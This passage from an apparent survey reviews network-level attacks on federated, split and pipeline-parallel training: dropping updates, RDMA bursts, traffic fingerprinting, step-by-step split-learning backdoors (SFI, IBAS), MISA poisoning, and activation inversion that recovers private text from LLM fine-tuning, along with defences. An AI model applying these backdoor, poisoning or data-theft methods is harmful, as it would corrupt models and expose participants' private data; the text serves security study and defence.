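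4. After several rounds, it averages each client's credits and starts to block the clients with the highest averages. It updates the list after every later round.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.3 when clients A and B take part, falls by 0.2 with A and C, and rises by 0.1 with B and C. The average fall is 0.25 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.05 for C, so the attacker blocks A.

This attacker controls part of the network and also enrols one client of its own, which can follow the protocol. An attacker who controlled only the network could do step 1 but not step 2, unless the server published the global model or sent it unencrypted.

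The attacker has to wait long enough to avoid blocking the wrong clients, but start before the model has learned the class. It rarely gets clear evidence of which clients hold the class. When 15 of 60 clients hold it and the server picks 10 at random, only about 4% of rounds include none of the 15. Severi and colleagues started the attack at round 30. By then, the attacker had correctly identified an average of 10 of the 15 clients in one experiment, but fewer than 5 in another. With unencrypted updates, it would have found at least 14 in both.

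### How much damage dropping does

Severi and colleagues used three datasets. They divided the handwritten digits in EMNIST among 100 clients, and used 60 clients each for Fashion-MNIST and DBPedia-14, a set of encyclopaedia articles in 14 categories. The server picked 10 clients per round. Fifteen clients held the target class, which made up at least half of their data. The table shows the final accuracy on that class when the clients encrypted their updates:

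| Data | No attack | 5 random clients blocked | 5 chosen clients blocked | 10 chosen | 15 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55% | 53% | 38% | 13% | 1% |
| DBPedia-14 | 53% | 54% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy across all classes fell by about 1% on average, so a server that monitored only this figure would probably not detect the attack.

The attack did the least damage on EMNIST, partly because the attacker identified the fewest clients there. Severi and colleagues suggest that the classes in the other two datasets are more distinct, so the model forgets the target class in rounds when no client supplies examples of it, and the loss rises clearly. The damage also depends on the class. In longer runs with five clients blocked, accuracy on another DBPedia category fell from 87% to 22%, but accuracy on one type of clothing fell only from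 95% to 94%. The paper highlights a fall from 87% to 17%, but that result is for unencrypted updates.

In a Fashion-MNIST experiment with 60 clients, an attacker who could observe only 20 of them still cut accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value. The attack worked better when the observed group was more likely to include clients with the target class, as it might be if the attacker controlled the network in a region where those clients were concentrated.

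A few malicious clients make the attack much stronger. They attack from the endpoints, so encrypting the link doesn't stop them. In the tests, they trained on mislabelled examples of the target class and multiplied their updates by 10. With five such clients, when the attacker also blocked five honest clients, accuracy fell to 0% on all three DBPedia categories tested.

The server can limit poisoning by clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, but clipping can't replace the updates the attacker has blocked. On EMNIST with clipping and unencrypted updates, blocking seven clients reduced accuracy from 80% to 59%, and seven poisoning clients reduced it to 66%. Combining the two attacks reduced it to 40%.

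### Selecting useful clients more often

Severi and colleagues also proposed a defence, *up-sampling*, in which the server uses the attacker's method to find the clients that help most with a class, then doubles their chance of selection. If it identifies 15 of 60 clients, each has a 1 in 30 chance of filling any one place in a round, and each of the others has a 1 in 90 chance.

The server usually has better information than the attacker. It can test each client's update separately, while the attacker sees only the combined effect of a round. The next table again shows accuracy on one class with encrypted updates. The attacker blocked 10 clients on EMNIST and 5 on the other datasets, and used the same number of poisoning clients:

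| Data | No attack | Blocking | Blocking, with up-sampling | Blocking and poisoning | Blocking and poisoning, with up-sampling and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 76% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 47% | 39% | 71% | 2% | 69% |
| DBPedia-14 | 54% | 12% | 84% | 0% | 79% |

Accuracy with up-sampling is often higher than before the attack because few clients hold the target class, so choosing them more often helps even when there is no attack. The tests don't include up-sampling without an attack, so they don't show how much of the attack's damage remains.

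Secure aggregation removes the server's advantage by hiding the individual updates from it. Accuracy in the last column falls to 63% on EMNIST, 65% on Fashion-MNIST and 77% on DBPedia. The protocol would also have to clip the updates itself, since the server could not see them.

Up-sampling requires the server to know which group to protect and to have examples from it. It also fails if the attacker blocks every client with the relevant data, in which case Severi and colleagues suggest recruiting new clients. A simpler check that might also help is for the server to look for clients it selected whose replies stop arriving after a certain round. However, phones often drop out for ordinary reasons, and the experiments didn't test this check.

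### Slowing a cluster with short bursts

In a data centre, an attacker can slow training without controlling any part of the path between the workers.

RDMA performs poorly when packets are lost, so networks that carry it over Ethernet usually combine two mechanisms. With *flow control*, a switch whose queue is nearly full signals the device sending to it to pause. With *congestion control*, a switch marks packets when a queue grows long, and the receiver reports the marks to the sender, which quickly cuts its speed and then raises it gradually.

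*LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how these mechanisms can work against each other. When several machines briefly send at full speed to one switch port, its queue fills and the switch pauses its neighbours within microseconds, before congestion control can react. Queues then build up in the neighbouring switches, which also mark packets from other connections. The senders of those packets slow down even though they share no link with the burst.

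The slowdown lasts much longer than the burst. In a simulation, a connection running at 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) dropped to zero within a millisecond and took about 60 milliseconds to recover. If the burst repeats every 60 milliseconds, the connection averages about half its normal speed, while each attacking machine sends less than 2 Gbps on average.

The attackers are machines that share the network with the victims, such as those of another cloud customer. They don't read or alter the training messages, so encryption doesn't stop them. A channel attacker could cause a similar slowdown more directly by delaying packets. An attacker who controlled a switch might also be able to mark packets falsely. End-to-end encryption can't protect the mark because switches have to be able to change it. Wang and colleagues did not test either method.

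They tested the bursts on a real cluster of eight servers, each with one GPU. The victims ran NCCL Tests, which exchange data between GPUs as training does but don't train a model. The attack reduced the speed of these exchanges by 18.23% to 56.12%, depending on their type. At the upper end, an exchange would take about 2.3 times as long. A training job would slow down less if its GPUs could keep computing while they exchanged data.

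The description of this test lists one server as both an attacker and a victim. If that isn't a misprint, some of the burst traffic competed directly with the victims' traffic, although the test was meant to measure only the indirect effect.

#### How easy the bursts are to detect

Wang and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to detect because many monitoring tools average traffic over a second, which hides a one-millisecond burst. In simulations, it also directly overloaded only about half as many ports as an earlier flooding attack. But they did not test it against a detection system. On the real cluster, they used 10-millisecond bursts so that the monitoring tools would show the effect clearly, and the tools recorded many pause messages. An operator who tracked pause messages could therefore notice a problem but would still have to find its source.

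The researchers propose tracing pause messages back to their origin, monitoring traffic at intervals of a millisecond or less, and reserving network capacity for each customer. They tested none of these defences, and they say that RDMA networks still lack good ways to isolate customers from each other. Tracing and monitoring would also have to keep up with very fast links.

### What sizes and timing reveal

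Encryption does not hide the size of a federated client's upload or the quiet period before it, when the client is training. The upload's size depends on the number of parameters, so a model with 2 million parameters usually produces an update of about 8 MB. The quiet period's length depends on how much computation the model needs and how fast the device is.

Three studies used such patterns to identify the type of network. They mainly compared convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which often process images, with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process sequences such as sensor readings.

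In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) ran the clients and the server on one computer. They recorded packet sizes, directions and the time between packets, sometimes with web browsing in the background. They trained three standard classifiers on 16 recordings and tested them on 23 others. One classified every recording correctly, and the other two made one mistake each (95.65% accuracy).

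This result shows little about real networks, where congestion and lost packets would change the timing. The classifiers may also have learned to distinguish the training tasks rather than the architectures, because all the CNNs trained on pictures and all the RNNs on a record of sunspots.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, December 2025) used a Wi-Fi network with three clients: a small Jetson Orin computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook. The attacker was a passive channel attacker that recorded encrypted traffic at the access point. The models included four kinds of CNN and five kinds of RNN, trained on several datasets. One classifier used general statistics, such as packets per second, another used the distribution of packet sizes, and a third combined their answers.

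In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) studied an attacker near a 5G base station. 5G encrypts the data packets, but the base station also broadcasts unencrypted messages that set when each device sends or receives and how much. A radio receiver can pick these up without access to the network. Each message carries a temporary identifier that changes when the device reconnects, so FLINT first groups the identifiers by device. Two identifiers that are active at once must belong to different devices, while one that appears just after another disappears probably belongs to the same device. In a ten-minute recording, this method correctly matched all eight identifiers to three devices.

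FLINT then estimates which scheduling messages the receiver missed. For each five minutes of traffic, it examines how activity varies over short and long periods, how regular the rounds are, and how they change. Besides CNNs and RNNs, it recognises Transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The table gives F1 scores for the last two studies. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

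| | Shuvo and Hossain | FLARE | FLINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | one computer | Wi-Fi, three clients | 5G, three clients |
| Types to tell apart | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Result when the classifier knows every type | 95.65–100% accuracy | F1 of 0.98–0.99 | F1 of 0.93 |
| Result with unfamiliar traffic | not tested | F1 of 0.88–0.91 | rejected 11.1% of it |

FLARE's F1 scores fell on unfamiliar models. About 15% of the traffic it labelled as CNN came from something else, and it missed about a fifth of the RNNs. One of the simpler classifiers, which used only the general statistics, did slightly better than the combined one on these models. The differences were small compared with the variation between tests.

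FLINT's result with unfamiliar traffic is a much bigger problem for an attacker. FLINT labelled 88.9% of this traffic as one of its three types, although some of it was unrelated to federated learning. In a busy 5G cell, an attacker would first need another way to find the devices that were training a model. The F1 of 0.93 might also be too high, because the description of the method doesn't rule out recordings of the same training run appearing in both the training and the test data.

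### Does the architecture matter to an attacker?

Knowing that a client trains a CNN is much less useful to an attacker than knowing its exact layers. Attacks such as gradient matching need those details and also the messages that encryption hides. An attacker who can enrol as a client receives the full model anyway. A project's purpose often reveals the model type too, since a model that reads X-rays is likely to be a CNN or a Transformer.

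Shuvo and colleagues tested whether the information helps an attacker who limits a client's connection speed. In the FLARE experiments, the attacker took away two-thirds of the speed it thought the client needed. When it correctly identified a CNN, limiting one client delayed training by 109% if the server waited for every client. When it mistook the CNN for an RNN, the delay was only 0.1%, because the client still had enough capacity. When it correctly identified an RNN, the delay was 20%.

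This shows that the attacker needs to know how much capacity the client uses, but it could measure that directly from the encrypted traffic without identifying the architecture. It could also limit the connection more severely, although that would be easier to notice.

In the FLINT experiments, when the server waited for every client, jamming one client's radio signal lengthened the affected rounds from 44 to 243 seconds if the client trained a CNN, and from 26 to 195 seconds if it trained an RNN. Final accuracy hardly changed in either case. Shuvo and colleagues present the slowdown as a benefit of identifying the architecture, but they did not compare it with jamming by an attacker who didn't know the architecture. Jamming severely slowed both types of client, so the attacker may not have needed to know which type it was jamming.

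The timing of updates could reveal information about patients, which is more sensitive than the architecture. Purim, Oliveira and de Souza (2026), in *Metadata privacy and obliviousness in distributed learning via a bulletin board*, describe a hypothetical hospital that sends an update whenever it finishes evaluating a new patient. Someone who watched both the emergency entrance and the network could match arrivals with updates, then look for update sizes or frequencies that go with certain kinds of patient. A hospital could avoid this by sending its updates at fixed times.

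### Padding: the defence with test results

Padding adds meaningless data so that messages of different sizes look alike. In the FLINT experiments, Shuvo and colleagues compressed updates where possible, then padded them to 5 MB or 10 MB:

| Client's model and padded size | Still identified correctly |
|---|---|
| CNN, 5 MB | 0% |
| CNN, 10 MB | 85.2% |
| RNN, 5 MB | 100% |
| RNN, 10 MB | 100% |
| All tests together | 79.8% |

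Padding increased traffic by 14% to 89% but did not change the timing of the rounds, which FLINT relies on heavily. Shuvo and colleagues do not explain why 5 MB protected the CNNs so much better than 10 MB. If they trained the classifier only on unpadded traffic, an attacker who also trained on padded traffic might overcome even that protection. The test did not include Transformers.

Purim and colleagues built a prototype, BEDLAM, that also hides who communicates with whom. Participants post encrypted messages to a shared bulletin board and collect them from it, rather than contacting each other directly. The software pads each message to a multiple of 1,024 bytes. In a small split-learning test, the padding added only 1.4% to about 197,000 bytes of training data per step. In the most private version, neither participant knew the other's identity, and a step took about 135 milliseconds,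 compared with 107 for an unprotected version that also used the board. A direct connection would be faster than either.

The BEDLAM paper does not test the design against an attack. The padding adds little overhead because it hides very little. Two models whose messages differ in length by more than 1,024 bytes would still produce padded messages of different sizes. An eavesdropper on a participant's own connection could also see when the participant contacted the board. The design doesn't address dropped or delayed messages.

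### Steady traffic and spare routes

Hiding the regular timing of training requires *traffic shaping*, which changes when a client sends data. Shuvo and colleagues suggest random upload times in the FLARE paper, and FLINT calls for defences that disguise both the size and the timing of each round. Neither paper tested such a defence. Random delays would slow training whenever the server had to wait for a delayed upload.

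In constant-rate sending, the strictest form of shaping, the client sends the same amount of data every second and fills the gaps with dummy data. These studies did not measure its overhead. For example, a client that normally uploads 10 MB in 2 seconds of a 44-second round would upload 220 MB if it sent at that speed throughout. It could spread the 10 MB over 44 seconds instead, but the update doesn't exist until local training ends, so the round would take almost twice as long.

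None of these measures stops an attacker from dropping messages. Redundancy, such as a second network route, could help if the attacker controls only one route. But a second route would mean paying for another connection, and it would not help if both routes passed through the same router near the server. Severi and colleagues mention networks that can route around faults, but they tested only up-sampling, which replaces missing updates with those of other clients that hold similar data.

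A server can also update the model whenever a message arrives, without waiting for slow clients. This prevents one blocked client from stalling the others, but late updates can damage the model. When Shuvo and colleagues briefly jammed an RNN client in such a system, the model's loss kept rising for about 15 updates after the jamming ended and then gradually recovered.

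## From 2023: altering activations in transit to poison or mislead a split model

An attacker who controls an unprotected split-learning link can change the activations sent to the server and the gradients sent back. Altered activations can teach the model a wrong response during training, or change its answer for a single record after training.

Most of the attacks on training are attempts to plant a backdoor, which makes the model assign any image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has chosen. The usual method is to add images with the trigger and the wrong label to the training data. In split learning, an attacker outside the client can't do that and can only work with the activations, labels and gradients.

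### An autoencoder between client and server

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, placed a network between an honest client's output and the server's input. Their attacker is the server. It knows the architecture of the client's layers, receives the labels, and has as many images as a client, from the same source. The trigger is an 8 × 8 square of random pixels. The attack has four steps:

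1. The attacker trains two complete copies of the split model on its own images, one on clean images and the other on triggered ones.
2. It runs each image through the clean copy, and the triggered version of the same image through the other copy. If the trigger works, it saves the two sets of activations as a pair.
3. It trains an autoencoder to turn the first set of activations in each pair into the second.
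4. During the real training, it passes a random half of the client's activations through the autoencoder before they reach the server's layers. It returns the gradient with respect to the autoencoder's output straight to the client.

The model stayed about as accurate as usual on clean images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but in most tests the trigger's success rate was close to zero, which is worse than guessing.

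Tajalli and colleagues explain the failure with the chain rule. If a neuron in the client computes z = wa, the gradient for its weight is dL/dz times a. Suppose a is 2 for the clean image and would be 5 for the triggered one, and the server's gradient gives dL/dz = 0.5. A client training on the triggered image would get a weight gradient of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, but the honest client gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. The attacker could correct this by multiplying the gradient by 5/2, but it doesn't know the client's values. The same mismatch occurs at every earlier layer.

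This argument shows that the client won't take the same training step as a poisoned client, but it doesn't rule out some other gradient producing a backdoor. The autoencoder may also have been at fault, because it learned from the attacker's copies of the model, which may represent images differently from the real client. The server's layers may have learned to react to patterns that the real client never produces, even when given the trigger.

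In a second attack, the server runs a surrogate client on data in which some samples contain the trigger. It returns gradients of the combined loss αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂, where L₁ is the honest client's loss and L₂ the surrogate's. The attack reached 100% success on MNIST but failed in most tests on the other two datasets. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that MNIST is so simple that the trigger survives the client's few layers unaided, so the server's poisoned layers can react to it. A smaller trigger of 4 × 4 pixels worked at most 30% of the time on MNIST.

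Someone on the link could insert the same autoencoder and would probably get the same poor results.

### Two backdoors that took hold

Both successful attacks start by building a network that encodes images much as the client does. The attacker is again the server, which both papers call semi-honest although it manipulates the training.

In 2024, Yu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Chronic Poisoning*, presented SFI, which is short for steal, finetune and implant:

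1. **Steal.** The client and server train normally. When one client's turn ends, the server freezes its own layers and trains a shadow version of the client's layers on its own images, some of them triggered. An extra classifier has to recognise the triggered images from their activations, which makes the shadow network more sensitive to the trigger.
2. **Finetune.** The server trains the shadow network and its own layers together, without the client.
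3. **Implant.** The server freezes the shadow network and its own layers, and resumes training with the clients. The gradients it sends them come from two losses. One is the normal classification loss. The other, as in feature-space hijacking, pushes the client's activations towards those of the shadow network.

The server needed between 500 and 2,500 images of its own. With ten clients and a ResNet-18 network cut after its first block, the results were:

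| Data | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, SFI | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.6% | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 51.4% | 91.2% |

The attack lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points, which a client might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect. The server's images came from the same datasets as the clients', so an attacker with less suitable images might do worse.

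Xi, Peng and Tang (2025), in *IBAS*, dropped the hijacking loss and altered the activations instead:

1. For the first ten passes through the data, training runs normally. After each pass, the server freezes its layers and trains a "parrot" of the client's network on public images, so that the frozen layers classify the parrot's activations correctly.
2. The server adds the trigger to public images and runs them through the parrot.
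3. From the eleventh pass, it replaces one client record in every batch of 32 with one of these poisoned activations, and changes that record's label to the target class.
4. It trains on the altered batch and returns the resulting gradients to the client.

A server that doesn't know how many layers the client has can train parrots of increasing depth and stop when an extra layer no longer lowers the loss. In one test against a client with three convolutional layers, the success rate was 14% with a one-layer parrot and 94% with a two-layer parrot.

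Xi and colleagues say the client learns the backdoor from the gradients. However, the client applies the poisoned record's gradient to its own clean image, the mismatch that Tajalli and colleagues described. IBAS may work mainly because the parrot's activations resemble those the client will produce when given the trigger, so the server's layers learn to react to the right pattern.

The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for four kinds of trigger. Without an attack, the model was 87.2% accurate. The last column is for an attacker who could poison the training images directly:

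| Trigger | Clean accuracy, IBAS | Backdoor success, IBAS | Backdoor success, poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNet) | 86.2% | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 86.3% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 85.1% | 84.3% | 98.9% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 84.2% | 77.9% | 99.9% |

The two lower success rates are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 71.8% for the overlay and 84.3% for the warping in what seems to be the same test.

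#### Conflicting results for the earlier attacks

Xi and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks and got very different results. With the patch trigger, the autoencoder succeeded 92.4% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 10.5%, about the same as guessing. Tajalli and colleagues had found that it created almost no backdoor and left accuracy normal. SFI had a success rate of 83.8% and a clean accuracy of 38.7%, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 91.8% and 88.2%.

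A model that puts nearly every image in the target class gets a high backdoor success rate even if it hasn't learned a trigger. The autoencoder result therefore looks like a failed training run. The differences could come from the network, the cut point or how each team set up the attack, so this comparison is weak evidence that IBAS is better than SFI.

Xi and colleagues argue that detectors such as SplitGuard would struggle to catch IBAS, since the attack leaves the client's task unchanged. They don't test this claim, but it is plausible because 31 of the 32 records in each batch still produce ordinary gradients.

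#### Could an attacker on the link do the same?

IBAS is the easier of the two to carry out from the network. If the client sends its labels with the activations, a channel attacker could replace one record per batch, and the honest server would train on the altered batch. The parrot learns through the server's layers, which the attacker would not have. The attacker might instead train the parrot to imitate recorded activations, as FORA does, but nobody has tested this combination.

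SFI is harder, because its second stage changes the server's layers directly, which a channel attacker can't do.

### MISA: poisoning both halves of a SplitFed model

Some attackers only want to make the model less accurate. *MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023) studies this in SplitFed, where one server holds the later layers and another combines the clients' early layers. The attackers are 20 of the 100 clients. They never see the later layers, but they can poison them by sending bad activations.

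For an activation z with a given label, a malicious client sends

ẑ = λz + (1 − λ)z̄ − 1.5σ,

where z̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the attackers' own activations with that label. The 1.5, as in *A Little Is Enough*, keeps the shift within normal variation. Wan and colleagues set λ to 0.05, which leaves a trace of the original value so that the poisoned activations aren't all identical. If z = 2, z̄ = 1 and σ = 0.4, the client sends 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.45.

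The malicious clients also alter their copies of the early layers. They start from the average of the honest copies and move as far from it as they can while keeping the sum of squared distances to the honest copies within the largest such sum for any honest copy. An algorithm chooses among three directions for this move, favouring the one that has shifted the shared model most. To calculate the move, the malicious clients need the honest copies or good estimates of them, although Wan and colleagues describe attackers who control only their own training. An eavesdropper near the averaging server could read the honest copies from an unencrypted link.

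The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each part of the attack cost on CIFAR-10. AGRT is an earlier attack that alters only the early layers and has to know which robust rule the servers use:

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Activations only | Early layers only | Both (MISA) | AGRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 52.1% | 5.9 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 42.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.8% | 4.6 | 30.0 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
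| Median | 72.8% | 5.6 | 22.7 | 37.9 | 30.8 |

Wan and colleagues attribute MISA's strength to a mismatch between the two poisoned halves. The combined attack did more damage than its two parts added together when the defence was Krum or the median, but slightly less when it was the trimmed mean.

Altered activations did little harm by themselves. Sending the wrong labels, which takes no calculation, caused a drop of about 7 points under each rule. A channel attacker who wanted to damage a SplitFed model would therefore do better to alter the traffic to the averaging server as well.

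### Is SplitFed harder to poison than federated learning?

Wan and colleagues present MISA as a challenge to the belief that SplitFed resists poisoning. That belief comes largely from *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022), which found that model poisoning did about a fifth as much damage in SplitFed as in federated learning. Khan and colleagues also had 20 malicious clients out of 100, and assumed that these clients knew every honest client's update.

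The advantage depends heavily on how much of the model the clients hold. The figures are again percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Network and rule | Federated learning | SplitFed, early cut | SplitFed, middle cut | SplitFed, late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 47.0 | 14.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 |
| VGG11, median | 39.5 | 6.8 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 49.3 | 9.1 | 29.4 | 41.4 |
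| AlexNet, median | 29.2 | 7.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 |

Only the early cut comes close to a fivefold difference. At the late cut, three of the four tests show almost no difference. Khan and colleagues explain that a client with fewer layers has fewer parameters to hide a harmful change in.

The two papers don't really conflict. Khan and colleagues altered only the clients' layers and left tampering with activations, the new element in MISA, to future work. Wan and colleagues tested mainly a cut after the third of five convolutional layers and didn't compare the results with federated learning. They also found that attacks grew stronger as the cut moved deeper. MISA shows that an attacker can affect the server's half of the model, but SplitFed with an early cut may still be safer than federated learning.

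### Changing the answers of a finished model

A model can stay split between a device and a server after training, with the device sending activations for every new record. Suppose the server's part is one neuron that reports a fault when 2z₁ − z₂ is above zero. The activations (1, 3) give −1, so it reports nothing. If an attacker changes the first number to 2 in transit, the result is 1 and the server reports a fault that doesn't exist. The attacker could also replay activations captured from a different record.

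Two studies used the exchanged activations less directly, to work out how to alter the input image so that the model misclassifies it.

#### A substitute model built from intercepted features

*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who intercepts the activations but knows neither half of the model. The attacker trains a substitute model and finds small changes to an image that fool it, hoping they will also fool the real model.

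The intercepted activations arrive as one long list of numbers, so the attacker first has to recover their shape. Neighbouring points in an image tend to vary together, which leaves a pattern in the list that repeats once per row. If the pattern repeats every 16 numbers, each row is 16 wide. This method found the right width in every test with 512 intercepted lists, but it was less reliable with small samples.

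The attacker then trains the substitute to reproduce the intercepted activations and, if possible, the final answers. The table shows how often the altered images fooled three target networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker could also send each target up to 100 queries:

| Target | Answers only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | 69.6% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.7% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
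| VGG16 | 63.4% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

An attacker who saw only the activations and the correct label for each training image did much better than one who saw only the model's answers. With no queries and each pixel changed by at most 8/255 of its range, having the activations raised the attacker's success rate against ResNet56 from 61% to 96%.

An ordinary eavesdropper would find this hard, because training the substitute requires images matched to the activations they produced. In the tests, the attacker had 5,000 such images. A customer of the service could collect matching pairs by submitting images and recording the activations. The paper also assumes that the attacker can get around any encryption, for example by extracting the key from the device through a side channel.

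#### SLADV: preparing the attack during training

In *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave this role to a malicious server in U-shaped split learning. Their attack, SLADV, needs no labels and no knowledge of the client's layers. During training, the server builds a shadow version of the client's first layers and compares the shadow's activations on the server's own images with the client's activations. It then adds the gradient of the difference, scaled by α, to the gradient it returns, which pulls the client's layers towards the shadow.

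After training, the server joins the shadow to its own layers and looks for noise that changes their output as much as possible. It adds this noise to the image, not to the activations. With 4,096 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the results were:

| α | Model's normal accuracy | Accuracy lost to the noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 80.3% | 21.3 |
| 1 | 78.1% | 29.9 |
| 100 | 75.7% | 31.1 |

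Images from CIFAR-100 worked even better, causing a drop of 35.2 points at α = 1. Even 128 of them caused a drop of about 20 points. Two standard attacks, which need labelled data, caused drops of 23.7 and 25.4 points with 4,096 CIFAR-10 images.

Fan and colleagues call such noise imperceptible, but they allowed changes of up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly ten times the 8/255 limit in the previous test, and people would probably notice it.

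An attacker on the channel could train the shadow by reading activations and altering the returned gradients, but would need the server's layers to compute the noise. In Fan and colleagues' setup, the server sends those layers to the clients when training ends, so an eavesdropper on an unencrypted link could copy them.

### Protecting the link

Some of these attacks work at least partly by reading alone, which message authentication doesn't prevent:

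| Attack | Tested attacker | Would authentication stop it on the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | server | Yes |
| SFI | server | Yes, though a channel attacker could not run all of it anyway |
| IBAS | server | Yes |
| MISA | clients | Yes |
| Substitute model | someone who intercepts activations | No, this needs encryption |
| SLADV | server | Only in part, since the version with α = 0 alters nothing during training |

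Authenticated encryption covers every row, but only against an attacker on the link who doesn't have the key.

### SafeSplit: undoing a client's training

Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, designed a defence against malicious clients in U-shaped split learning. The clients take turns, so a backdoor planted by one passes to the next. The server can't see the data or the clients' layers, and it can't compare clients directly because each starts from a different model. SafeSplit therefore checks how the server's own layers change during each turn:

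1. The server keeps a copy of its layers from each of the last N turns, where N is the number of clients.
2. It breaks each change down into low and high frequencies, as image compression does, and compares the low ones. Honest training that is well advanced should change these little, whereas a new backdoor should change them more.
3. It measures the angles between the saved copies and how quickly those angles change, to find turns that pushed the layers in an unusual direction.
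4. It accepts the latest copy only if both scores are among the N/2 + 1 lowest. Otherwise it goes back to the most recent copy that passes, and the next client starts from the matching client layers.

With ten clients, a copy has to be among the six lowest on both scores. Four copies fall outside that majority on each score even when nobody is attacking, so SafeSplit can discard honest work. A client whose work is discarded can still contribute in the next round.

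Rieger and colleagues tested SafeSplit on five image datasets, usually with two malicious clients out of ten, and report that it kept backdoor success below 5%. The defence assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

SafeSplit might also catch a backdoor that a channel attacker planted by altering one client's messages, since it examines only the effect on the server's layers. Authentication would stop that attack before the server trained on the altered data. It would work even if the attacker controlled every client's link, which would leave SafeSplit without the honest majority it needs. Rieger and colleagues have each client sign the layers it passes to the next client, but those signatures don't cover the activations and gradients that the client exchanges with the server.

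### Telling tampering from noise

On a radio link, interference can change activations too. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) proposes a detector that separates this noise from deliberate tampering before the receiver uses the activations. It is based on a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The reconstruction is usually poor when the input is unlike the training data. A third network disturbs the codes during training, so that the system learns to tell normal data from data that closely resembles it.

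If the link corrects errors or resends damaged messages, message authentication makes this detector unnecessary against a channel attacker. Some systems may instead accept slightly damaged activations to save time, since a neural network can often tolerate them. Ordinary message authentication would reject these messages, so the detector could be useful there, but an attacker who kept the changes within the normal range of the noise might still evade it.

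## From 2025: large language models trained in stages across the internet

A large language model may need more memory than any one volunteer's computer has. Pipeline parallelism lets volunteers train the model together over the internet, with each computer, or stage, running only a few layers.

Link encryption keeps out anyone who taps the connection, but it doesn't protect against the participants themselves, who may be strangers. A middle stage has to decrypt its neighbours' messages to process them, so a dishonest participant running that stage can read everything that passes between the earlier and later layers, and can send on anything in its place.

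Robust averaging doesn't solve this problem. The median of five gradients can ignore one bad value because all five estimate the same quantity. In a pipeline with one computer per stage, the next stage receives a single set of activations and has nothing to compare it with. If the third of eight stages introduces an error and each later stage enlarges it by half, the error is 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times as large at the end. The gradients that the last stage sends back are then wrong for every stage, including those before the attacker. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that forged gradients have a narrower effect because they reach only the stages before the attacker.

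### Reading private text from a middle stage

Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, tested what an attacker running a middle stage can learn by recording the activations it receives. The attacker runs the third of six stages and follows the protocol while a client fine-tunes a public language model, training it further on private text. Gradient matching wouldn't work here because it needs the whole model and its full gradient, and each stage has only part of both.

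Their method, the activation inversion attack, takes advantage of the public starting model:

1. The attacker downloads the original model and runs public text from Wikipedia through the layers that come before its own stage.
2. It saves each passage together with the activations that the passage produced. These pairs form the shadow dataset.
3. It trains a second language model, with 12 layers, to turn the activations back into text.
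4. It gives this inversion model the activations it recorded during the client's training.

The inversion model learns from the original model's activations, but the client's activations come from a fine-tuned version. The attack still works because fine-tuning changes the activations only a little. For the same text, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was close to 100% in the early layers and above 50% in the later ones. Dai and colleagues had the client train for five passes through its data to make this change as large as possible, which made the test harder for the attacker.

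The table gives two scores for the recovered text. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words and BLEU-4 the overlap in runs of up to four words. A perfect copy scores 1 on both.

| Private text | GPT2-XL: ROUGE-1 / BLEU-4 | Bloom-7B1: ROUGE-1 / BLEU-4 | LLaMA3-8B: ROUGE-1 / BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal records | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.54 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText) | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.77 |
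| Scientific papers | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.60 |
| Mixed text (The Pile) | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.89 |

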